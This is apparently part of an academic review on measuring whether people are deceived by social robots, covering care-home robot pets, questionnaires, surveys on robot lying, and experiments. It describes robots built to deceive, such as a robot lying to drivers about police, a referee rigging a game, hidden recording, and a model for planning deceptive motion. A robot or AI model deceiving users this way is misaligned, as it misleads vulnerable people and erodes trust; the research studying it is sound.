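Close observation can sometimes do better than this, particularly when someone records the order of events. *Pet-Robot or Appliance?* (Marchetti, Grimme and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at two Danish care homes where an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner had frightened residents. The researchers built a friendlier machine called Sanne, which looked like a large orange plastic toy cat with no fur and a fixed smile. It was eventually meant to wash floors, but the prototype could not. Thirty residents took part, most of them with severe dementia.

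From about two hours of video, Marchetti and colleagues selected 37 situations. They coded 16 reactions as positive, 11 as neutral and one as negative. In the other nine, the resident ignored Sanne or could not notice it. These figures suggest that Sanne was welcome, or at least tolerated, but they don't show what people took it for. The one negative reaction was a kick from a resident who, the researchers later learned, hated animals. Perhaps this resident thought Sanne was a cat, or perhaps knew it was a plastic cat and disliked it anyway.

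Ten residents tried to lure Sanne closer as one would a real cat, by whistling, clicking their tongues or rubbing their fingers together. The video also showed that those who touched Sanne petted it first, then scratched it, knocked between its ears or tried to lift it by the head, apparently to find out what it was made of. Few people would knock on the head of a cat they thought was real, so by then these residents were at least questioning whether Sanne was one. The knocking doesn't prove that they had known all along that Sanne was a machine, since it may have been how they found out. A researcher who saw only the luring might have concluded that all ten believed Sanne was a real cat.

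Staff introduced Sanne as a floor cleaner seven times, as a cat six times and as "it" five times. (Wang and colleagues list this study as one with a neutral introduction, which fits only the last five.) Residents readily accepted the floor cleaner but were more sceptical of the cat, and two of them asked technical questions about it. So residents do not simply believe whatever staff tell them about a robot. The study supports little more than that, because the numbers are tiny and staff chose what to say to whom. They may have said "cat" to the residents they expected to enjoy it, or to those who already seemed doubtful.

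Marchetti and colleagues conclude that residents knew Sanne was a machine even while they played with it as a cat, and did not seem confused by this. If so, people with severe dementia do not always mistake a robot for an animal. Sanne's looks may have helped, since hard orange plastic is easier to recognize as a machine than fur is. The conclusion is also based on residents who spoke to Sanne or handled it, so it may not apply to those who watched it go by in silence.

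In one exchange, a resident noticed a good deal about the robot Sanne, but her remarks don't settle whether she took it for a real animal. She greeted it with "Hello little dog", stroked it and found that it was hard on top. A staff member asked whether it didn't look nice. The woman agreed that it was cute and "could easily be a regular one", but added that it couldn't say anything. She got the species wrong, but noticed two things that did not fit a real animal. She seems to have been comparing Sanne with a real dog, which someone who simply took it for one would have no reason to do.

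The researchers also created a false impression on purpose. One of them stood in the background and steered Sanne with a hidden remote control, so that it would seem to move by itself. Residents very probably believed that it did, but nothing in their reported behaviour shows which of them had this impression. They could know that Sanne was a machine, knock on its head to make sure, and still be mistaken about who was driving it. The researchers know that this false impression was likely only because they arranged it.

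### Why smiles and fear are poor evidence

Persson and colleagues argue that people's feelings about a robot don't reveal what they take it to be. They sorted residents' reactions by whether the feelings were mainly positive or negative and by whether the resident seemed to judge the robot living or not living. They describe some people who enjoyed a robot as an object and others who were uneasy about one they treated as an animal.

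Harry is the best example of someone enjoying the robot cat as an object. He noticed that it stared straight ahead, said that such cats were "fixed" and "not mobile", and added that they were still great. But he also called it a "poor thing" and refused to touch it in case he lifted it wrong. His remarks suggest that he took it for an object, although he was as cautious as someone might be with a live kitten.

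Other cases are harder to classify than the sorting suggests. A resident called Paul said that a robot cat could "scare the crap out of anyone" and that it should have been a dog. Persson and colleagues group him with people who took the robot for a living animal, but concede that they can't tell from his comment whether he did. Another resident, Stig, laughed at a barking robot dog, called it "a funny one" and barked back. Persson and colleagues discuss him among people who took the robot for an artefact, yet another resident told the researcher that "Stig thinks it is real". She may have been right, or she may have been teasing him.

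These doubts weaken any claim about how often each combination of feeling and belief occurs. But they don't support the idea that feelings reveal belief. If observers could read beliefs from smiles or fear, they would not have had so much trouble telling what Paul and Stig believed.

### Fast and slow thinking

Wang and colleagues propose a way of telling deception from play in principle. They draw on dual-process theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). Applied to a robot cat, the first version of their account runs as follows:

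1. The cat meows. Type 1 thinking matches the sound to a familiar pattern, and the resident at once takes the cat to be hungry.
2. Type 2 thinking may check this impression against other evidence, such as the cat's hard body or the food that stays on its mouth.
3. If the check corrects the impression, the cat has not deceived her.
4. If Type 2 thinking does not step in, or only finds reasons to keep the impression, she accepts it as true. This is deception.

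Deliberate thinking can make matters worse at the last step. The person who felt the hard body of a robot cat and decided that it "must be injured" had noticed something that didn't fit and explained it away. Viviane, a resident in Persson and colleagues' study, apparently did the same. She noticed that the robot cat on her lap didn't move at all and took this as a sign of how calm it was.

Wang and colleagues suggest that dementia makes deliberate thinking less consistently available, so first impressions persist more often. They add that people without dementia also respond socially to machines, and that knowingly playing along is not deception. In one of their examples, someone put a robot cat to bed on the sofa at night and said how much she loved it, although she knew it wasn't real. On their account, her affection isn't evidence of deception because she hadn't accepted anything false.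 Under Danaher's first-pass definition, she also wasn't deceived if she had no misleading impression. Unlike the dual-process account, though, that definition doesn't explain how people come to accept or reject an impression.

None of the 26 studies measured either type of thinking. To apply the theory to the resident with the purée, an observer would need to know what she first thought and whether she then reconsidered, but the observer sees only the feeding. If the observer infers from the feeding that her deliberate thinking failed, that is a guess, and the theory adds no evidence for it. The theory is mainly useful for showing that we need a record of a person's first judgement and of how further thought affected it.

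Wang and colleagues' own examples show how easily this can go wrong. They cite two questions as evidence that people believed a robot had lifelike qualities. One woman asked her daughter, of Paro, "Is this child a seal?", and another person asked NAO, "Will you grow up?" Both questions may presuppose a living thing, but asking a question is also one of the few ways an onlooker can tell that someone is thinking deliberately. Instead of answering, the daughter asked her mother whether she knew where the child had come from, and her mother wondered if it was somewhere cold. If the mother went on thinking that Paro was alive, that was not simply a failure of her reasoning, since she had asked for information and her daughter had avoided giving it. Elisabeth did much the same when she asked Flora whether the cat was alive.

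Wang and colleagues' account of deception as a failure of thinking also struggles with deceptions that thinking could not reveal. The residents who met Sanne could have reasoned flawlessly and still not discovered the person with the remote control, and reasoning would not reveal a concealed camera that records while a robot averts its eyes. The account is reasonable for the people Wang and colleagues were writing about, who mistake a machine for something with life or feelings, but it does not work as a general definition of deception by robots.

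In the revised version of the review, Wang and colleagues instead describe deception as suspending disbelief without being aware of it. This definition fits people whose beliefs about a robot shift back and forth, like the residents who, according to their caregivers, understood that a robot cat was not a real animal but often came to believe it was when it moved. Such people know what the robot is, but for a while they stop using that knowledge without noticing.

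But the new wording fits some of the plainest cases of deception badly. A resident with dementia who has never grasped that Paro is a machine has no disbelief to suspend, though the first version covers her easily. The new wording may also include people whom hardly anyone would call deceived. Someone absorbed in a good film may be quite unaware of having set aside the fact that it is a film. Unlike the resident, she would presumably remember that fact as soon as anyone asked. If that is the test, an observer has to do more than watch, because a person's lack of awareness isn't visible.

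### Which cue caused the response

To make robot cats less misleading, a designer would need to know which features to change. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that particular cues prompt particular responses. On this view, breathing and blinking lead people to think that a robot is alive, sick or dead, while playful movements lead them to think it has intentions. Resemblance to a baby or a pet leads them to give it an age or a role and to look after it.

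Each pairing is plausible, but the studies can't confirm any of them because the cues occur together. A robot cat has fur, purrs, turns its head and rolls over, often while a care worker says how sweet it is. Any of these might be why a resident reaches out to it. The same cue can also prompt different thoughts. Viviane called her robot cat calm because it was still, while other people called a motionless robot dog dead and wondered whether Miro, an animal-like robot that was switched off, was sick.

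Comparisons sometimes arise by accident. In a few of the homes that Redmalm and colleagues studied, the robots' meowing and barking stressed some residents, so staff silenced the robots or turned them off and found that they worked just as well. Staff had permanently switched off one woman's robot cat, and she praised it for being so calm and never making a fuss. She kept a bowl of water and cat food for it in her room.

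Her cat could not have held her attention by purring or moving, so those cues were not necessary to keep her response going. They may still have started it, if she first met the cat while it was running. Her case is consistent with what caregivers said about residents who changed their minds when a cat moved, since a cue that convinces one person that a cat is real may not be needed for another. What she believed remains uncertain. The food and water suggest that she took the cat for a real one, but in her reported remarks she does not say where the bowl came from or what she made of the food never going down.

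Observation is good for refuting sweeping claims. One person who lovingly puts a robot cat to bed, knowing it is a robot, is enough to show that affection does not require a false belief. If the story is accurate, the resident who wanted to take the cat to a vet shows that some people do mistake these robots for real animals. To learn how common such mistakes are, and whether they would still happen without the fur, the purr or the care worker's influence, researchers would have to give comparable residents the same cat with and without its purr, have staff say the same words about it every time, and find out what the residents believe by some means other than watching them stroke it.

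## What questionnaires and interviews show

Instead of watching residents stroke a robot cat, researchers can ask people what they think of it. Some have asked what people believe a robot is or has, for instance whether it is alive or wants anything. Others have asked whether people judge a robot deceptive. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can suggest opposite conclusions about whether someone is deceived. A woman who thinks her robot cat is hungry has no reason to call it deceptive, while a visitor who does call it that is presumably not deceived by it.

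### The Godspeed scales

In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) put together five short questionnaires for people who build robots, called the "Godspeed" questionnaires. Following an instruction such as "Please rate your impression of the robot", people choose a number from 1 to 5 between two opposed words or phrases. The pairs for anthropomorphism are Fake/Natural, Machinelike/Humanlike, Unconscious/Conscious, Artificial/Lifelike and Moving rigidly/Moving elegantly. Those for animacy, or how alive the robot seems, include Dead/Alive, Mechanical/Organic and Apathetic/Responsive. The researcher averages each person's answers within each questionnaire.

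Researchers check that the items belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people's answers to the items agree more closely. A common minimum is 0.7. Bartneck and colleagues report values between about 0.86 and 0.93 for anthropomorphism, and 0.702 for animacy. A high alpha suggests that the items measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show whether that thing is a belief.

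The scales record users' impressions of a robot, and Danaher's first-pass definition of deception also uses the word "impression". But the word can mean either how a robot looks or what someone believes it to be, so a high rating may not show that a user has been deceived. Someone can call a stuffed cat lifelike while knowing it is dead. Averaging the ratings makes this problem worse. Suppose one visitor gives a humanoid robot 5 on every anthropomorphism pair except Unconscious/Conscious, where she gives it 1. Her average is 4.2. Another visitor believes the robot is conscious and gives it 5 on that pair, but he finds it stiff and fake and gives it 2 on the other four. His average is 2.6. If the robot is not conscious, he has the false belief but the lower score.

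Bartneck and colleagues did not design the scales to detect false beliefs. They advise using the scores to compare robots, or versions of a robot, rather than as absolute values, because it is extremely difficult to establish how anthropomorphic a robot objectively is. They also expect the same experiment to give different results in twenty years, once people have grown used to robots. There is therefore no score above which a user counts as misled.

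### The InStance questionnaire

A more ambitious instrument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for predicting what something will do. One is to apply the laws of physics, as a chemist does to predict how molecules will behave. Another is to rely on how the thing was designed, as a driver does when pressing the brake. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent and predict its behavior from the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

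Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, created the InStance questionnaire to find out whether people ever take the intentional stance towards iCub, a humanoid robot. Participants see 34 scenes of three photographs each. Under each scene is a slider between two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour in mental terms and the other in mechanical terms. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, describes a scene in which iCub leans towards an opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. The two sentences are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". In another of Datteri's examples, iCub looks at a ball on a table that also holds a pyramid and a cube, and the sentences are "iCub likes round objects" and "iCub categorises objects by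 their shape".

A score of 0 is completely mechanical and 100 is completely mental. The 106 Italian speakers who took part averaged 40.73, and averages for single scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Individual ratings from these 89 tended to be near the ends of the scale, so they were mostly choosing one sentence or the other.

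Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards robots, partly because the average score was significantly above 0. This is weak evidence because nobody can score below 0, so any hesitation or careless use of the slider raises the average. The scene that averaged 78.16 is better evidence, since most people must have preferred the mental description of it.

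But people can prefer a description without believing it. Marchesi and colleagues themselves note that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states. Datteri borrows a distinction between the "attribution question", which is about the mental states that people ascribe to robots, and the "belief question", which is about the ones they sincerely think robots possess. He points out that InStance can't separate the two, but thinks this rarely matters for how researchers use it. It matters a great deal for deception, because a participant who picks the cheating sentence without believing it has no false belief about iCub.

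The instructions also make pretence easy. Participants had to say which sentence more plausibly described the story in the photographs. Someone who reads a comic strip about a mouse plotting revenge will mention the revenge when describing the story, whether or not she believes mice can plot revenge. The cheating sentence has a similar advantage because only it explains why the opponent is looking away.

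The mechanical sentences also have problems. For a scene in which iCub hands a girl the ball she is pointing at, the mechanical description says that it "tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri argues that tracking something arguably involves representing it internally, which is already rather mental. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The supposedly mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, so Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 of the pairs. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* presents a later version that still relies on photographs and paired descriptions. Its developers found that its structure was reliable, but that doesn't help establish whether respondents believe the robot has mental states.

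An earlier study that Marchesi and colleagues describe suggests a simple improvement, which is to ask participants how confident they are in their answers. Participants explained the behaviour of a person or a humanoid robot, such as making a fantastic cake or burning it. They gave similar ratings to both and explained both in terms of mental causes, but they were less confident about their ratings of the robot. This is what one would expect if some of them were unsure whether to take their own answers literally, though it doesn't prove that they were speaking figuratively.

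### A large literature with little about belief

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* and found that people tend to attribute mental states more to robots than to computers, and more to humans than to robots, although this seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. The tendency also varies with the person's age and motivation, and with the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. Some findings conflict, which Thellman and colleagues attribute to the use of different kinds of evidence, such as self-reports, behaviour and brain activity.

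A newer review by Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable questionnaires on whether people attribute minds to humanoid robots. They screened 501 papers, kept 11, and found no standard instrument. Most of the questionnaires measured the attribution of mental states only as one factor among others. Thellman and colleagues thought that researchers used a variety of terms in largely the same way, but *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) criticizes the terminology as inconsistent.

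Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few of these studies set out to discover whether people believe robots really have minds. He suspects that researchers don't find the question very important, perhaps because of Dennett's influence. On a common reading of Dennett, attributing beliefs to a machine is just a useful way to predict it. Psychologists can therefore study how people predict robots without asking whether people believe the robots have minds, but they need to know what people believe to tell whether a robot has misled them.

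### Casual descriptions and considered opinions

In a 2008 experiment by Susan Fussell and colleagues, participants saw a photograph and read transcripts of a health interview. The interviewer was either a robot or a human, and was polite for half the participants and impolite for the rest. Participants summarized the interview in their own words and marked adjectives about the interviewer as true or false. Later they answered a survey asking whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They described the robot in human terms quite freely in the summaries and adjectives, but hardly at all in the survey.

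The summaries and the survey do not necessarily conflict. If a robot says something rude, "the interviewer was rude" is a fair description of what it said, and someone can mark it as true without believing that the robot was in a bad mood, which is what the survey was about. So the different answers need not mean that the summaries revealed what people really believed and the survey only what they were willing to admit. Another result is harder to explain this way. People who had encountered the robot interviewer tended to attribute more of a mind to robots in the survey. Talking about one robot in human terms may have slightly shifted their considered opinion of robots too.

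*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports a similar gap from a 2019 study by Jaime Banks, which used tests of whether people can work out what someone else is thinking. In a typical false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and another child moves it while she is out. The correct prediction is that Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Participants reasoned about robots in such tests much as they reasoned about humans, but they were unwilling to say explicitly that robots have minds. Again, both responses can be sincere. A robot with outdated information will go to the wrong place whether or not it is conscious, so predicting its behavior requires keeping track of its information.

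When people's words and actions differ, researchers often assume that the actions are more honest, since rationalizations can affect what people say. *An Implicit, Non-Verbal Measure of Belief Attribution to Robots* (2020) describes an attempt to develop a non-verbal test for this reason. In preliminary results, the verbal and non-verbal measures did not always agree.

We can't tell from such results which measure to trust. In an experiment by Kiesler and colleagues (2008), a robot questioned people about their health. They responded to it socially and tried to establish common ground with it, as they would with a person. But they knew it was a machine, so their behaviour would have been a poor guide to what they thought it was. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues give two reasons why people might treat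 a robot like a person while knowing better. They may be taking part in a shared pretence or following a norm, such as returning a greeting.

### AIBO's owners and AIBO's playmates

People also talk about robots when no researcher has asked them to. In 2003, Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published an analysis of 6,438 postings in online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Three-quarters of the forum members wrote about it as technology, 60% attributed mental states to it, and 59% described a social rapport with it. At least 35% must therefore have written about it both as technology and as something with a mind. Only about 12% wrote as if it had moral standing, for instance as if it deserved respect.

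One owner put AIBO in a corner before getting changed so that it couldn't see him, and took this as proof that he treated it as if it were alive. His "as if" suggests that he did not think it was. AIBO does have a camera, so the precaution was partly reasonable. Without his remark, an analyst might have recorded him as someone who believed that the robot was watching him. Most postings probably contained no such clarification, because enthusiasts don't need to keep telling each other that their pets are machines.

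In a study published in 2009, Gail Melson and colleagues had 72 children aged 7 to 15 play with AIBO and with a living dog, and interviewed them about both. More of the children attributed mental states, a capacity for friendship and moral standing to the living dog than to AIBO, and the children spent more time touching the dog. But more than 60% said that AIBO had these qualities too, and the children were as likely to give commands to AIBO as to the dog. The comparison with the living dog shows that the children were not just saying yes to every question.

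Only about one in eight forum members attributed moral standing to AIBO, whereas most of the children did. Age may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the children were asked about moral standing, while forum members had to raise the subject themselves, which few people do. The forum figure may therefore be too low, because members who didn't mention moral standing were counted as not attributing it, and the children's figure may be too high if some of them had no opinion until an adult asked for one.

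It is also unclear whether a child who has just been playing with AIBO is still playing when the interview begins. Children may keep playing even when they know how a robot works. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which children who had been shown that a robot was mechanical still treated it as socially as the other children did.

### Questions that invite or block pretence

Suppose an interviewer wants to know whether a care-home resident thinks her robot cat is hungry. If the interviewer asks "Is he hungry today?", a resident who is pretending will happily say yes, because the question fits into a game of looking after a cat. The interviewer would then overestimate how many residents are deceived. Asking "Can this machine feel hunger?" would lead to an underestimate, because the wording reveals that the cat is a machine and makes yes sound foolish, so a resident who had believed in the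 hunger until that moment may say no.

Asking about robots' general abilities, as Fussell and colleagues did in their survey, leads people to stop any pretending, but it also changes the subject from this robot to robots in general. The resident might agree that robots don't get hungry and still think her cat does, because she hasn't realized it is a robot. An interviewer could instead ask what would happen if nobody fed this particular cat for a week. Someone who is pretending could answer that it would starve, but she would have a reason to drop the pretence if the interviewer then asked, in an ordinary voice, whether somebody ought to buy cat food. This could still fail, because relatives and staff in the Swedish nursing homes brought food for robots they knew to be robots.

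Questionnaires may work better if they openly offer a figurative answer. Kneer describes earlier research in which he and Michael Stuart asked whether artificial agents knew things in morally charged situations. Participants could choose a weaker option that put "knowledge" in scare quotes, but most rejected it. This is some of the best evidence that people are not always speaking figuratively when they use mental words about machines, but it is limited because "know" is an undemanding word. Plenty of people would say without scare quotes that their phone knows where they are, but they might not apply "hungry" or "fond of me" to a robot just as literally.

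A robot's own explanations, or a carer's, might prompt people to use mental language before an interview starts, so wording can affect their answers even without leading questions. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a platform for studying this, described in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*. A simulated robot performs the same actions each time, while a language model explains them in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms. If people's descriptions of the robot changed with the explanation, the robot's actions could not be the cause.

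All of these methods are harder to use in dementia care. The people who tried out InStance averaged 33 years of age and 16 years of education. Comparing two sentences about three photographs requires attention and memory that many residents no longer have, and a resident who struggles with the task may move the slider for reasons unrelated to the robot.

### Whether people judge a robot deceptive

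In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, the survey that AIhub reported on, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked people about deception directly. Each of 498 participants read one of three short stories, which illustrated Danaher's external, hidden and superficial state deception. In the external story, a robot tells an elderly woman, Maria, that her dead husband is still alive. In the hidden story, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home records people without their knowledge. In the superficial story, a robot in a home goods store expresses pain while moving something heavy with a human co-worker. Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also wrote how they would justify the behaviour and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

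| Story | Average deceptiveness | Average approval | People who said nothing could justify it | Share who blamed no one else for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to Maria about her husband | 62.4 | +22.7 | 10 | 78.6% |
| Recording people in the rented home | 78.3 | −74.6 | 58 | 19.9% |
| Expressing pain in the store | 60.4 | −39.3 | 38 | 75.3% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the expressions of pain, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the expressions of pain, so they evidently don't use "deceptive" just to mean "bad". Many justified the lie as a way to prevent harm or spare Maria's feelings. In the recording story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property as another deceiver, which suggests that they also considered who wanted the footage.

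The expressions of pain matter most for the philosophical dispute, since Danaher thinks that signals of this type are usually not deceptive. Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about the story about pain than about the others, but they found no significant difference. This is some evidence that Danaher's view departs from ordinary usage, but it isn't decisive, because people disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of the deceptiveness ratings was 33 points, and when asked for a justification, 46 people mentioned the robot's programming or said that a robot can't deceive.

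The comparison between types also calls for caution. Each type had only one story, so nobody can tell whether people object to hidden state deception in general or to secret recording in a holiday home, which they would presumably resent just as much if the camera were not in a robot. And when Rosero and colleagues asked people which behaviour they had been rating, only about 60% in the recording group, 64% in the lying group and 72% in the pain group explicitly named the intended one. The others may have had the same behaviour in mind and expressed it vaguely, or they may have been rating something else.

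### Whether people say that a robot can lie

Kneer asked 333 people in the United States a narrower question. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced human employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. In half the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had slipped out without Ken knowing, so what he said was accidentally true.

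When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. People also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

Kneer also asked whether Ken had actually deceived the guest. Nearly everyone said yes when the statement was false, but fewer than 20% did when it was accidentally true. So most people distinguish lying from deceiving much as philosophers do, and will not say that someone was deceived if he ended up with a true belief. This fits definitions that make deception depend on its effect. It doesn't show that people would drop the requirement that deception be intentional, because Ken's statement was deliberate in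 every version.

The story also presents the robot as having beliefs and aims, which is the most disputed point about real robots. It says that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, and it describes the robot as able to make its own decisions. A participant who is sure that no existing robot thinks can still answer that this one lied, as she might say that the computer HAL lies in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kneer's results are therefore good evidence that people will apply the word "lie" to a robot with beliefs and aims, but weak evidence that they think any robot they might meet has them.

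### What a misled person cannot report

Someone who reads about the robot housekeeper knows that it is recording, but a guest in the house does not, and if the deception works, she will never describe it as deception. A more convincing robot will therefore attract fewer complaints. Suppose a hundred guests stay with a robot that averts its eyes while a concealed camera runs. Sixty take the averted eyes to mean that nothing is watching them, and forty give the matter no thought. If a researcher asks whether the robot deceived them, all hundred will say no, so their answers will not distinguish the guests who were misled from those who formed no impression.

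Rosero and colleagues say that their findings on hidden recording provide "strong evidence for the negative consequences of such dishonest anthropomorphic designs". They measured disapproval among people who had read about the recording. This may indicate how guests would feel if they found out, but not how many guests the robot would fool, or whether its humanlike features would contribute to the deception. Conversely, readers could well rate the invitation from Babel and colleagues' party-loving vacuum cleaner as highly deceptive even if it fooled nobody.

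Judgements about stories are more useful for Danaher's considered definition, which requires a signal to violate the norms that people associate with it, because asking people is a reasonable way to discover their norms. The disapproval of the robot that expressed pain suggests that many people have a norm against such displays, which Danaher's account hardly allows for. To be more certain, a researcher would have to ask what people expect of a robot's cry of pain, as well as whether they approve of it.

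To study the impressions a robot gives, it is better to ask guests what they believe about it than to ask whether it is "deceptive". An engineer can check the answer to "Is anything recording you at the moment?", so a researcher can compare each guest's reply with the facts. However, the question itself may prompt a guest to look for a camera. The method also works less well for beliefs about a robot's feelings. If a resident sincerely says that her robot cat is fond of her, the researcher knows what she believes, but Turkle and Danaher would still disagree about whether she is wrong.

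A researcher can also wait until the end, reveal the camera, and ask guests what they had assumed. Some of the sixty would say that the robot had deceived them. Some of the forty might say so too, since a person who never thought about the camera can easily come to remember trusting the robot not to look.

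## What controlled experiments show

A controlled experiment can show both that people are mistaken and that the robot's signal caused the mistake, though most experiments on deceptive robots have measured something else. For example, a researcher who installs a hidden camera knows what it is recording, so she can tell whether guests are wrong about it. She can also give half the guests a robot that keeps its eyes still and see whether fewer of them think that nothing is watching.

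### What researchers have measured

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 human-robot interaction (HRI) studies in which a robot deliberately deceived participants. The studies appeared between 2010 and 2023 and had 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The table sorts the studies by the measures the review lists for each, and most appear in more than one row.

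| What researchers measured | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the interaction | Engagement, amusement, how likeable the robot was | 10 |
| Trust | Trust questionnaires, tokens given to the robot in a game | 8 |
| Whether people noticed or suspected a deception | "Is the robot deceptive?" | 6 |
| Behaviour or performance | Donations, exercise repetitions, speeding | 4 |
| Whether the robot seemed intelligent or purposeful | "The robot wanted to win" | 4 |
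| Attachment | Having a bond with the robot | 2 |
| Whether people held a false belief | Guesses about where the robot was heading | 2 |

Only two of the 16 studies compared people's beliefs with the truth. A third, by Marynel Vázquez and colleagues, came close. A robot referee secretly evened out the wins in a whack-a-mole game, and the 24 students who played struggled to tell its honest mode from its dishonest one. The students probably accepted some false results, but the researchers measured their suspicion, not their beliefs about who had won.

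The review puts wrong guesses and reports of noticing a trick under one heading, "perception of deception". But a person who guesses wrong has been fooled, while a person who reports a trick has seen through it, at least by the time she reports it. In one of the studies, a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People called it cheating when the robot changed its gesture after seeing its opponent's, but tended to call it a mistake when the robot only announced the wrong result. Both groups had noticed that something was wrong, so their answers show how they explained the false result, not whether they believed it.

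Trust is no better a guide to deception. In a driving simulation by Kantwon Rogers and colleagues, a robot assistant lied about the presence of police. Trust fell when people found out, whatever apology the robot gave. An undiscovered lie would presumably leave trust unchanged, so a researcher who used lost trust to detect deception would miss the most successful lies. The drivers' behavior is more informative. Of the in-person participants, 45% complied with the robot, explaining that it seemed to know more about the situation than they did. This suggests they believed it, though a driver could also follow such advice as a precaution.

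Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They mainly criticize researchers for measuring psychological outcomes in inconsistent and sometimes ambiguous ways. They call for standard definitions and more use of psychological theories and methods.

### Guessing where a robot is going

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) is one of the two studies that scored beliefs. It defines deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing a robot is not heading for its actual goal. The researchers first asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw misleading paths for a disc moving towards one of two targets. The volunteers exaggerated in about two-thirds of cases, sending the disc towards the wrong target before turning it towards the right one. Some of their other paths switched back and forth, and a few stayed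 ambiguous by running between the targets until the end.

To let a robot plan such paths itself, Dragan and colleagues modelled what an observer would infer. The model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. A goal therefore seems less likely the more of a detour the robot would have made on its way there. For a movement *ξ* from the start *S* to the current position *Q*, the probability of a goal *G* is

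P(*G* | *ξ*) = (1/*Z*) × [exp(−C(*ξ*) − V(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−V(*S*, *G*))] × P(*G*)

Here C(*ξ*) is the cost of the movement so far, and V is the lowest cost of reaching the goal, from the current position or from the start. P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot arm could reach either of two bottles directly at a cost of 10, and both seem equally likely at first. (The figures are invented.) The arm has spent 5 and now needs at least 5.5 more to reach the left bottle or 7 more to reach the right one. Going left would cost 0.5 more than necessary and going right would cost 2 more. The probability of the left bottle is then

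e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^−2) ≈ 0.82

If the arm is going for the right bottle, its movement has lowered the probability of that goal from 0.5 to 0.18. With only two possible states, this is misleading on any of the measures that Fallis and Lewis consider. To deceive, the robot chooses the path that keeps the probability of its true goal as low as possible throughout the movement.

Dragan and colleagues tested whether this fools people by showing online participants a video that stopped partway. Each participant said which target the robot was heading for and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Among 234 people, the exaggerated paths produced far more wrong guesses than a straight path did, whether a volunteer, the animator or the model had designed them. In a second comparison, with 313 people, exaggeration was the most deceptive, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model also worked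 for a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles.

These experiments provide everything an effect-based definition requires. The program sets the robot's destination, the guesses indicate where people think it is going, and the comparison with the straight path shows that the robot's motion caused the difference in their guesses.

The guesses are still an imperfect record of belief. A participant with no idea must still pick a target, and will pick the wrong one half the time. The confidence ratings help distinguish guesswork from belief. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were unsure, but a surprisingly large number were confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one target when it was moving straight up the middle. A correct guess can also rest on a mistake, as when one person who watched the arm picked the right bottle because they misunderstood how it could swing.

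In another experiment, 12 people played a game in which they had to work out which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot reached deceptively. Seven players thought it had tricked them on purpose. The other five did not, and three of them put the odd movement down to how the arm was built, saying, for example, that it had to stretch. If a researcher had recorded only whether players thought the robot meant to deceive them, these five would have appeared not to have been misled.

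How often people meet the robot also matters. Dragan and colleagues had 51 people guess the robot's target in six rounds. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration was much less effective, since people can work out the right target if the robot always points to the wrong one. A robot that sometimes told the truth kept people guessing wrong for longer. A single test can therefore overstate how much a signal would mislead someone who lives with the robot, at least if that person finds out each time what the robot was really doing. These participants saw the end of every movement, but someone living with a robot that records in secret may never get such feedback.

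### Uncertainty and false belief

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, object to relying on a single guess made mid-movement, because people have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. They had 60 people aged 18 to 25 watch a simulated robot travel to one of two targets 20 times. While it moved, each person adjusted a slider between 0 (left target) and 1 (right target).

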